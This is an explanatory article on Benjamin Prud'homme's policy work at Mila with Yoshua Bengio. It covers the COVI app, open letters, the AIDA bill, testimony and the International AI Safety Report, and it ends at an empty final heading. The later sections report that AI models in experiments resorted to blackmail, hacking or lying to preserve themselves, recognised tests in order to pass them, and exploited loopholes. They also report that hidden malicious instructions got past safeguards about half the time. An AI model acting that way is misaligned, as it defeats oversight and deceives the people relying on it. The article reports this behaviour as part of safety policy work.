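# Benjamin Prud'homme's policy collaboration with Yoshua Bengio on frontier AI safety

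## Who is Benjamin Prud'homme, and how did he come to work with Yoshua Bengio?

Benjamin Prud'homme is a Quebec lawyer and the vice-president for policy, safety and global affairs at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, has warned since 2023 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They have been colleagues since at least 2020. They worked on a contact-tracing app during the Covid-19 pandemic, and later on the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on advanced AI that Bengio chairs. Far more is on record about Bengio than about Prud'homme.

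Mila is an academic research centre that had more than 1,000 researchers and students in September 2022, according to its *Impact Report 2021-22*. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the main figures in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies today's chatbots. He received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He was Mila's scientific director until March 2025, when he became its scientific advisor and Laurent Charlin became interim scientific director, according to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025). Prud'homme is part of Mila's management. Mila's *Leadership Team* page lists him on the executive committee with Valérie Pisano, the president and chief executive.

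Their later work concerns general-purpose AI, models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and answers biology questions, but not a program that only reads X-rays. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as better ones appear. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, for example if someone used AI to help make a weapon, or if people lost control of an AI system that acts on its own.

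### From family law to Mila

Prud'homme had no visible connection with AI before 2020. The fullest account of his early career is Boivin-Breton's (2019) profile for the Bar of Montreal, *Mtre Benjamin Prud'homme*. He earned his law degree at the Université de Montréal, joined the Quebec Bar in 2013 and practised family law at the firm Robinson Sheppard Shapiro. His cases were mostly about divorce, custody and support payments, and some also involved private international or constitutional law. The Young Bar of Montreal named him its family lawyer of the year in 2015.

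He left private practice in October 2018 to advise Jody Wilson-Raybould, then Canada's justice minister, and stayed on under her successor, David Lametti. In March 2019 he moved to the office of the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, where he advised on human rights and multilateral relations. He told Boivin-Breton that he was most surprised in politics by how complex decisions were and how urgently people sometimes had to make them. The profile, published in December 2019, doesn't mention AI or Mila.

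Prud'homme probably joined Mila in the first months of 2020, though none of his biographies gives a start date. A staff list on Mila's website dates his entry to 10 March 2020. This is weak evidence of when he started, because a colleague's entry has the same date and his own now has a later job title. Someone may have created several web pages that day. By May 2020 he was listing Mila as his affiliation on a paper. The biographies also omit how he came to the institute, who hired him and when he first met Bengio.

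His first documented title was executive director of "AI for Humanity". He held it in spring 2021, when Mila and UNESCO invited proposals for what became the book *Missing Links in AI Governance*, and still held it in 2023, when Mila announced the finished volume. After that the titles vary. One undated page lists him as vice-president for "Policy, Society and Global Affairs", and a Mila conference programme has "Public Policy and Global Affairs". "Safety" was in the title by April 2025, the date of SCAI's *Benjamin Prud'homme* (2025), a biography for an AI safety conference in Singapore. The new word may well be a sign that the institute's policy work had followed Bengio's concerns, but no public explanation of the change accompanies the title.

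His duties are broader than safety. According to Mila's *Benjamin Prud'homme*, he leads the institute's work on AI governance and policy, learning and literacy, and responsible AI, and oversees "AI for Good", a set of applied projects. The same biography describes his focus as AI governance (especially in multilateral forums), human rights and the inclusion of marginalised communities, but does not list catastrophic risk among these areas.

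He also holds three outside appointments, according to RAi UK's *Benjamin Prud'homme*. He is one of UNESCO's AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, and he belongs to the UN's consultative network on AI and to OECD.AI, a network of experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. These appointments fit well with his earlier work as a ministerial adviser on multilateral relations, but they do not show what he argued in any of those bodies.

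### The COVI app

The earliest work that names both men is the design of COVI, a phone app meant to slow the spread of Covid-19 in Canada. In ordinary contact tracing, a health official asks a patient to recall everyone they met over the past two weeks and then tries to reach those people. This takes many staff, and patients can't identify strangers they were near. In 2020, several teams proposed using phones to record contacts instead. Most of their apps would give users a yes-or-no answer about whether they had been near someone who tested positive.

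*COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a graded estimate instead. Phones running the app would detect one another by Bluetooth, and each user would enter their age, sex, health conditions and any symptoms. A machine-learning model on the phone would combine these details with information about the user's encounters, including how contagious the other people had probably been. It would then estimate the chance that the user was infected and how contagious they had been on each recent day.

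Phones would then send each other these estimates. Suppose Alice and Bob spent a long time together three days ago, and Bob's phone now calculates from new information that he has probably been very contagious for four days. His phone sends Alice's phone an updated figure for the day they met. Her phone recalculates her own risk and displays advice to see fewer people, possibly before she has any symptoms, whereas a yes-or-no app would have had to wait for Bob's test result.

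The app would show them only recommendations, not a risk score. People react to scores in different ways, sometimes badly, and the designers also worried that an employer or shopkeeper might demand to see the screen.

There would be no data from real users at launch, so the team planned to train the model on synthetic data first. A simulator would generate this data by modelling an epidemic among artificial people who move about, meet, catch the virus and develop symptoms. The risk model uses observed symptoms and meetings to infer infections that can't be observed directly. Volunteers could later contribute real data under a pseudonym to improve both the simulator and the risk model. Health officials could also use the simulator to compare policies, for instance to find one that would keep the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1.

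### The privacy problem

Graded estimates made privacy harder to protect. In a yes-or-no app, a person who never tests positive sends no health information. With COVI, healthy and untested people would send risk messages too, so a central authority that handled those messages would gain data on nearly every user.

The designers tried to protect privacy by decentralising the app. The phone would do the calculation, messages would be encrypted, and the app would not use GPS. An independent non-profit would hold any data people volunteered and delete each record within 90 days. In the white paper, Bengio and his colleagues conceded that their messages still carried more privacy risk than the simpler kind, but they thought the risk was acceptable given the scale of the pandemic.

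In a separate letter, *Inherent privacy limitations of decentralized automatic contact tracing system*, Bengio, Ippolito and colleagues discussed the risk that would have remained in any app of this type. They considered a bare-bones app that records a contact when two phones come close and later alerts the contacts of anyone who turns out to be infected. Their main example is a hotel that wants to know which guests had Covid-19. It could leave a phone in every room. If the phone in Room 314 receives an alert about a contact on 1 June, the hotel can look up the guest's name in its register.

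If every copy of the app had to belong to a real person, a hotel couldn't run 1,000 phones, but it could still use ten employees to find out which room an infected guest slept in. The hotel could give each room a ten-digit code of ones and zeros. At night, employee 1 would switch on a phone only outside rooms whose first digit is 1, employee 2 only outside rooms whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only employees 1, 3 and 5 later received an alert for that night, the infected guest slept in the room with the code 1010100000. Ten digits allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 codes, enough for 1,000 rooms. The same method works for the 720 two-minute intervals in a day, so someone with ten accounts could work out which interval an exposure happened in, and perhaps who was standing there.

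The attack copies the behaviour of a real person walking down a corridor, so the letter treats it as impossible to block by technical means. An app that tells people about an exposure has to reveal something about the person who exposed them. The letter does not conclude that such apps are worthless, and notes that manual tracing leaks information too, since the patient gives an official the names and whereabouts of other people. But it leaves the problems that technology cannot fix to policy and law. Stronger legislation could deter hotels from trying the attack, and a health agency could give them coarse, anonymous information about local outbreaks so that they had less reason to. The letter also calls on designers to tell users about the remaining risks, because consent means little without that knowledge.

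That is the kind of argument a lawyer would make, but it shouldn't be attributed to Prud'homme, because it is unknown who wrote which passage. The letter has eight authors, and another of them, Max Jarvie, came from the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais. Bengio and Prud'homme are both named in the bylines of the letter and the white paper. The white paper lists 25 authors and gives Mila as Prud'homme's only affiliation. Its list of contacts by subject includes Bengio for machine learning and Yun William Yu for privacy, but not Prud'homme. A revised version of the letter, Bengio, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), *Inherent privacy limitations of decentralized contact tracing apps*, appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* with the same eight authors.

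In July 2020 the COVI team added a note to the white paper saying that the Canadian government had declined to endorse the app and would promote a different one. The team decided not to release COVI, so as not to split the public between two apps, and planned to publish the code and models for researchers and other governments. Because COVI was never released, nobody learned how good its risk estimates would have been in daily use. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a separate organisation from Mila, published a critical response that August, but it praised the team's risk analysis as excellent and hoped to draw lessons from it for other tracing apps.

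### Bengio's change of mind in 2023

The COVI team was concerned about surveillance, stigma and the misuse of personal data. Bengio's other public work at the time addressed similar concerns. From 2020 to 2022, he led a working group on responsible AI at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. When another Mila researcher, the law professor Catherine Régis, became co-chair of that group, Prud'homme welcomed the appointment in a Mila press release, *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022).

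Bengio had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and he accepted in the abstract its argument that a very capable AI might escape human control. But he expected human-level AI to be decades to centuries away, and he went on with his research. In an August 2023 essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he first responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, by looking for its mistakes. He found some, which reassured him, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language.

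GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He suspected that the gain came from more computing power, longer training and more or better data, rather than any fundamental change in design. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He therefore revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

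He did not expect progress to stop at the human level, for a reason he took from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. People share knowledge through speech at about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that only matched the principles of human intelligence would therefore soon surpass people.

Bengio thought AI could lead to catastrophe in three ways, through carelessness, malice, or the loss of control over highly autonomous systems. Malice worried him partly because someone could turn a harmless chatbot to hostile ends with a little further training, or with only the right instructions, and would need less technical skill than before. His reading in AI safety also persuaded him that nobody yet knew how to guarantee control over highly autonomous systems.

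Bengio presented these as one expert's judgements. He acknowledged that colleagues he respected disagreed with him strongly, that he might be biased, and that no statistics exist on living with machines more intelligent than people. He still argued for acting, because although a scientist should not claim more than the evidence supports, someone who has to make a decision may need to act well before the evidence is complete. He illustrated the difference with two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

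The adjustment was hard on Bengio. It took all winter and much of the spring, according to Time's 2023 profile, *Yoshua Bengio*. A BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never used that word. He signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, but they did not, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). In 2023 he also resolved to spend the rest of his career reducing catastrophic AI risks and developing AI that benefits everyone, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a biography from LawZero, the non-profit research organisation he founded two years later.

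Prud'homme has published no comparable account, and his biographies do not date or describe any change in his views on catastrophic risk. At the end of the August essay, Bengio thanked fifteen people, including Pisano, Mila's chief executive, but not Prud'homme. Prud'homme may still have advised him, since acknowledgements can omit colleagues who gave advice, but there is no public record that he played a part in Bengio's change of mind.

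## How did Mila support Bengio's public interventions?

In 2023, Mila helped publicise an open letter on the risks of AI that Bengio had signed, and circulated another in support of a proposed Canadian law. Bengio spoke to a parliamentary committee in 2024 as Mila's scientific director. By 2026 he had his own research organisation and was addressing such committees as an individual.

### The open letters

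The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released the pause letter on 29 March 2023. The signatories called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They argued that AI labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They thought the pause should be used to develop protocols that would make powerful systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, and they did not want all AI development to stop.

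Mila handled some of the publicity. Mila's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2023), published the same day, invited journalists to an online question session with Bengio and two people from the Future of Life Institute. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* summarised the session on the institute's website. Bengio conceded that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, and he called for international talks like those on nuclear weapons. Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* pointed readers to his essay about the letter. He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before AI began to advance unexpectedly fast.

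Pisano, Mila's chief executive, also signed the letter, according to EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*. Her signature shows personal support for the request rather than an endorsement by Mila.

Mila, as an institute, is not known to have taken part in the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, and the signature list gives his affiliation as the Université de Montréal and Mila. Other Mila researchers also signed, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn "risk of extinction from AI"*.

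In October 2025 Bengio signed a more demanding text, again organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Stuart Russell, another signatory, argued that this was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, had signed the 2023 statement, but Euronews (2025) noted that neither was on the new list. Pisano and other members of Mila did sign, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey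 Hinton join global call*.

Prud'homme signed a milder text, the Manhattan Declaration of September 2024. Bengio sponsored it with Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, after a meeting at the United Nations in New York. Mila published the declaration with its 21 signatories. It sets out ten principles for developing and governing AI. The signatories promised to prioritize research on making AI systems fit human values and on reducing both present harms and expected risks. They also called for international scientific cooperation that includes researchers from all parts of the world. They did not ask for a pause or a prohibition, so Prud'homme's signature does not show what he thinks of either.

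### Mila's letter for AIDA

Mila took a much larger part in a letter about Canadian law. In June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27, which would have replaced the country's consumer privacy law and also contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA was meant for "high-impact" AI systems. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later told MPs that companies would have had to identify and reduce the risks of these systems, keep records and give the public some information (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology in the 45th Parliament*). The bill did not define "high-impact", which the government planned to do later by regulation.

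By April 2023 the bill was moving slowly. Champagne called his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired, to an emergency meeting in Montreal. A Mila executive emailed people to ask them to sign a letter of support, explaining that the minister was concerned and had asked the council for its backing. The executive blamed the opposition's procedural tactics for the delay and warned that the bill might be delayed until 2024 if Parliament did not adopt it before the summer break. *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023) quoted the email but did not name the executive.

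The letter came out on 18 April and had 78 signatories when Hemmadi's article appeared. Bengio signed it, as did professors at the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, partners at the law firm BLG, and the heads of technology companies such as AltaML and Kinova Robotics. IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, added its support the next day in *Support for C-27's Bill Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023).

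The email listed Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of National Bank, Cirque du Soleil and three other large Canadian companies as signatories, but none of them was on the published list. Mila spokesperson Jeremy Gio told Hemmadi that Hinton had withdrawn, though Hemmadi did not report why. Gio explained the executives' absence by saying the list had been kept short and limited to people working directly in AI.

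The signatories admitted that one could argue for improvements to AIDA, but they called it "directionally sound" and wanted it passed before the summer. AI was developing quickly, and they expected a long wait for any rules if Parliament missed that date. According to Tech Newsday's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* (2023), they also thought the bill could be adapted to new uses of AI, because regulations and standards would supply the details later. They believed that legislating early would show businesses abroad that they could buy trustworthy AI from Canadian companies.

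Scassa, who sat on the same advisory council as Bengio, had seen the letter but had not signed it. She objected that the government had put AIDA forward without consultation, and that the minister who would enforce the law was also responsible for encouraging AI innovation. She saw no particular need to be first ("it's not a race"), especially since the regulations would take at least another two years. She wanted a more robust bill. Business executives complained that the bill left too many crucial details, including the meaning of "high-impact", to those regulations. Mila's signatories had praised this flexibility, but it worried companies trying to plan ahead.

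The two-year wait could support either side, since it gave Parliament a reason to start early but also meant that a quick vote would not protect anyone soon.

The letter was also less spontaneous than it may have looked. Mila is one of three institutes in a federal AI programme worth nearly $569 million, and it was gathering signatures for a government bill after the minister asked for help. This doesn't make the support insincere. Bengio kept pressing for the law and later said in an interview that he wished it were further along (infonews.ca, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wishes Canada's AI legislation was further along*).

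People could support AIDA without sharing Bengio's fears about catastrophe. Nicole Janssen, AltaML's co-founder, signed Mila's letter in April, but nobody at her company signed the extinction statement in May. She told BetaKit that AltaML agreed with the statement in principle but found its wording alarmist, which she thought weakened the message.

### Bengio's testimony in February 2024

Bengio's proposals went further than the bill. In November 2023 he attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British and American governments announced new bodies to test AI models for harmful capabilities. In an interview for *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute, will deliver landmark report* (Hemmadi, 2023), he said he wanted Canada to have a similar body because governments could not regulate something they did not master.

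He also wanted a licensing system for advanced models. A company would have to show independent scientists, commissioned by the government, that its system was safe, and it could lose its licence later if it behaved badly. Champagne did not rule this out, but wanted to see whether Canada's allies would do the same.

On 5 February 2024, Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he had also spoken to the US Senate in 2023. The committee's transcript, *Evidence* (2024), identifies him as the scientific director of Mila. Two law professors, Ignacio Cofone and Catherine Régis, spoke as individuals at the same hearing, although Régis was also affiliated with Mila.

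He asked the MPs to pass AIDA without waiting for a perfect text. He expected human-level AI soon, so he thought an imperfect law that regulators could adapt was better than none. But he shared Scassa's concern that enforcement would not begin for about two years under the government's plan. He proposed writing some requirements into the act itself so that they would apply as soon as it passed.

The first of these was a registry in which developers of systems above a certain level of capability would report their safety measures, security and safety assessment results to the government. A regulator would learn from these reports what the most careful companies were doing and make those practices conditions for future permits. The companies would pay to show that their systems were safe, which Bengio thought fair because they already had billions to spend on building them.

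A regulator can't easily measure capability in advance, so Bengio suggested starting with computing power. The threshold would be 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in a US executive order at the time. (The transcript has "operations per second", but the US figure was the total for a training run.) He defended it as a simple criterion that others had already agreed on, and it would not affect the great majority of AI systems. The regulator could change it later in light of new research and cases of misuse.

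Bengio also wanted the law to list national security risks and threats to society among its high-impact categories. Champagne had already proposed categories, but they mostly covered uses of AI that affect people directly, such as hiring or processing biometric data. Bengio's examples were based on what a system could do, regardless of its owner's intentions. They included systems that criminals could easily adapt to design weapons or cyberattacks, that could manipulate people at least as well as a human can, or that could copy themselves despite instructions not to.

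His last main request was that developers should have to register a system and demonstrate its safety both before they finished training it and before they released it. He thought AIDA neglected risks that arise this early. He referred the committee to a written submission for the details, and did not say in his opening statement whether anyone at Mila had helped him prepare it.

Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP, worried that the bill covered too much. A company in his riding was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, and he didn't see why a law should treat that as high-impact. Bengio replied that general-purpose systems needed more oversight because they could be the most dangerous if misused. He added that stricter rules for them would encourage developers to make specialised systems, which are limited to the knowledge their task requires and are much less dangerous.

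Perkins's second objection was harder to answer. He said Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a law, so a flawed act would stay flawed for a long time, while officials would have a "blank cheque" to fill in the rules. Bengio's case depended on giving regulators that role, because he wanted Parliament to settle the principles and regulators to adapt the details as AI changed and other countries made their own rules. This approach is faster but gives elected members less control, which Bengio was more willing to accept because he thought the danger might be only a few years away.

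Bernard Généreux, also a Conservative, asked whether the law would stop terrorists and scammers. Bengio said it would make Canadian companies protect their systems from criminals, but that only international treaties could deal with systems built elsewhere. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois compared the plan to drug approval, in which a manufacturer must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Bengio agreed, and added that governments treat bridges, trains and new ways of processing meat in much the same way. He saw voluntary codes as a useful first step, but he expected that without binding rules, careful companies would lose out to careless ones.

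### The end of AIDA and the founding of LawZero

In April 2024, nearly 60 organisations, companies and experts asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA and hold a full public consultation (ICLMG, *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation*, 2024). In September, Bengio told a conference in Montreal that the act was "probably not going to go through" (Hemmadi, *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is 'unfortunate'*, 2024). The act failed with the rest of Bill C-27 in January 2025.

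Scassa later told MPs that the lack of consultation had done lasting damage. AIDA had surprised industry, academics and civil society, and the government took nine months to publish a document explaining its approach. By then people had formed misconceptions that made the bill very difficult to advance. Scassa was an early critic of the bill and so not neutral, but her account fits the April 2024 letter's demand for consultation. She also noted that the government had introduced the bill five months before generative AI reached the public, and that the bill was not ready for the technology. That would help explain why Bengio wanted to add so much to the bill.

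Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director soon after the bill failed, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would have no memory or goals of its own and would act as a check on other AI models. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the organisation raised US$30 million from its first donors. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. The organisation planned to grow to more than 200 staff, but could not yet say how much money it wanted from Ottawa.

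### The hearings of March 2026

Bengio spoke as an individual before the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology on 12 March 2026, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026). The chair introduced him as LawZero's co-president and scientific director and as Mila's founder and scientific advisor.

He told the senators that AI systems sometimes pursue goals that conflict with what their users intend, and that companies do not know how to fix this. In experiments, some models had resorted to blackmail, hacking or lying to preserve themselves. More recently, several companies had reported that their most advanced models seemed to recognise when they were being tested, and then behaved in ways that would pass. He concluded that the companies' current methods for reducing these dangers were unreliable.

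The same finding complicates Bengio's 2024 plan. A developer can hardly demonstrate that a system is safe if it behaves differently when tested, and a government laboratory would face the same difficulty as a company's own testers. Bengio still placed the burden of proof on companies, arguing that those that could not give strong scientific assurances should not be allowed to deploy their systems. This policy is much stricter than a registry and, on current evidence, might rule out some of the most capable models.

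Bengio recommended two existing models for Canadian regulation: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, on which he had led a working group, and the California law SB 53. Both require companies to document how they assess and manage risks. He added that a regulator should also be able to tell a company to stop.

He put more weight on international politics than he had in 2024. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, and another country could lose access to them overnight if a government imposed export controls. He thought Canada probably could not afford to build frontier AI alone. He wanted it to work with European countries, Japan, South Korea, Australia and others to develop safe systems and reach agreements about their use, without waiting for the United States and China to act first. He admitted this sounded idealistic.

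Bengio also appeared before the House industry committee that month, alongside the law professor Michael Geist. Geist (2026) recalled in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* that Bengio received most of the questions. When one MP asked which parts of AI technology Canada should try hardest to control for itself, Bengio began his answer with the country's unusual supply of talented researchers. openparliament.ca lists him there as a professor at the Université de Montréal, again speaking as an individual. Mila is still represented separately in federal policy through Pisano, who sits with Bengio on the national AI council that accompanies Canada's 2026 AI strategy.

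## What did Prud'homme and Mila do for the International AI Safety Report?

Mila provided some of the staff for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has chaired since 2023. Prud'homme belonged to the Secretariat, which supports the report's production, from the May 2024 interim version to the February 2026 edition. None of the contributor pages lists him as a writer.

### The Bletchley mandate

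At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair a report for this purpose. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, the report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, but not produce new research. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio said the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments.

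Five publications had appeared by February 2026. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

Bengio then decided the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication and added short reports called Key Updates between the full editions. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks. A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was ready for a summit in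 India.

### How the report is made

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final decision on the first report's scope, writers and wording. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The company reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers and the Chair consider all comments and use those they think appropriate, so a government can criticise a finding through its nominee but can't veto it.

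If panel members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat first look for a consensus. If they don't find one, the Chair decides. Under the 2024 rules, members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section called "Differing views".

The Secretariat's formal duties are mostly administrative. It keeps the report on schedule, handles the recruitment of writers, convenes the panel, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. But it also advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, so someone in that position could influence the report without writing any of it.

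### Mila's staff and researchers

The contributor pages name these people from Mila, apart from Bengio himself:

| Edition | Mila staff in the Secretariat | Mila researchers who wrote or advised |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Benjamin Prud'homme | Danielle Goldfarb (writer), Sören Mindermann (scientific coordinator) |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Jonathan Barry, Benjamin Prud'homme | Goldfarb (writer), Mindermann (scientific lead) |
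| First Key Update, October 2025 | Barry, Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse, Cassidy MacNeil, Prud'homme | Shalaleh Rismani (writer) |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | The same five | Rismani (writer) |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | The same five | Rismani (core writer), Mindermann (scientific adviser to the Chair) |

Mindermann also worked on both Key Updates, which list him as independent rather than as a member of Mila. The UK part of the Secretariat was larger than Mila's, with eight named members in January 2025 and nine in February 2026. All of them came from the government's AI Safety Institute, which had become the AI Security Institute by the later edition. The interim report names no UK staff individually, so Prud'homme is the only person it names in the Secretariat.

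There is no public account of what Mila's Secretariat staff did day to day. The 2024 rules don't divide the work between London and Montreal, and Mila's French biography of Prud'homme says only that he contributes to the report. Mila's launch notice, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), says that the UK government provides the Secretariat and doesn't mention Mila's share.

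Mila's staff probably worked mainly for Bengio as Chair, while the UK institute ran most of the process. Mila's *Jonathan Barry* describes Barry as director of policy in Bengio's office, and Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil* gives her title as senior assistant and operations lead of the same office. The press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* came from the "Office of the Chair" and listed Mila's press office as a contact. Prud'homme had advised a foreign minister on multilateral relations, which would have been useful for dealing with 30 governments, but no source says that dealing with them was his job.

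Mila's website lists the January 2025 edition and the First Key Update among Prud'homme's publications. This does not show that he helped write them, because the site's author lists for these works also include the governments' nominees and the UK support staff. The reports themselves list the writers and the Secretariat separately, so his Secretariat credit is not evidence that he wrote or agreed with any finding. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio as Chair or of any other individual contributor.

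### What the 2026 edition found

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. On biological weapons, it notes that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. It was still unclear how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would stop someone who had the instructions.

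The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that can act with little human oversight, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI, though mainly to prepare attacks. AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks entirely on their own, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

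The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them. Bengio described the first of these problems to senators the following month.

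In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that safeguards had improved but were still easy to get around. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. At least 12 companies had published plans, most of them voluntary, for managing the risks of more capable models. The update also described how developers layer several safeguards, since each has flaws and one may stop what another misses.

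The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its figures soon went out of date. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. If the half-hour tasks followed the same trend, they would reach roughly an hour and a half to four hours within a year. The number of people using AI every week had also risen, from at least 700 million in the February edition to more than a billion in the UN panel's report. The judgement about loss of control also concerns the models of 2025, so it shouldn't be taken as reassurance about later ones.

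### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the evidence dilemma, which arises because AI capabilities change quickly but researchers need time to find out how those changes affect society. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, and then find them hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be hurt in the meantime.

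Biological weapons are a good example. Strict rules on AI models could slow useful medical research, and might achieve little if would-be attackers can't get the materials. But an attack would be the clearest proof that they can. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so before they knew whether attackers could get the materials.

The first full edition ran into the same problem. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI shared test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach, and that readers should assume AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

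The report leaves this choice to governments. Outside it, Bengio has argued for early action since 2023.

### No recommendations and a narrower scope

The 2024 rules required the report to be neutral on policy and make no recommendations, but gave no reason. Bengio and his co-chair on the United Nations panel made the same choice there to keep to the evidence and stop the work from becoming politicised, according to Mila's announcement of that panel's first report. This reason also fits the International AI Safety Report, whose panel includes nominees from countries as far apart on policy as China and the members of the European Union. These nominees can more easily discuss how often safeguards fail than whether a licence should be compulsory.

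The January 2025 edition of the report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation, that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that the new UN panel would cover the wider issues.

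In another foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw took a broader view of safety. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. Prud'homme's stated interests, human rights and the inclusion of marginalised communities, are also closer to bias and privacy than to most of the remaining topics. Prud'homme has not said publicly whether he supported the change.

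### How independent is the report?

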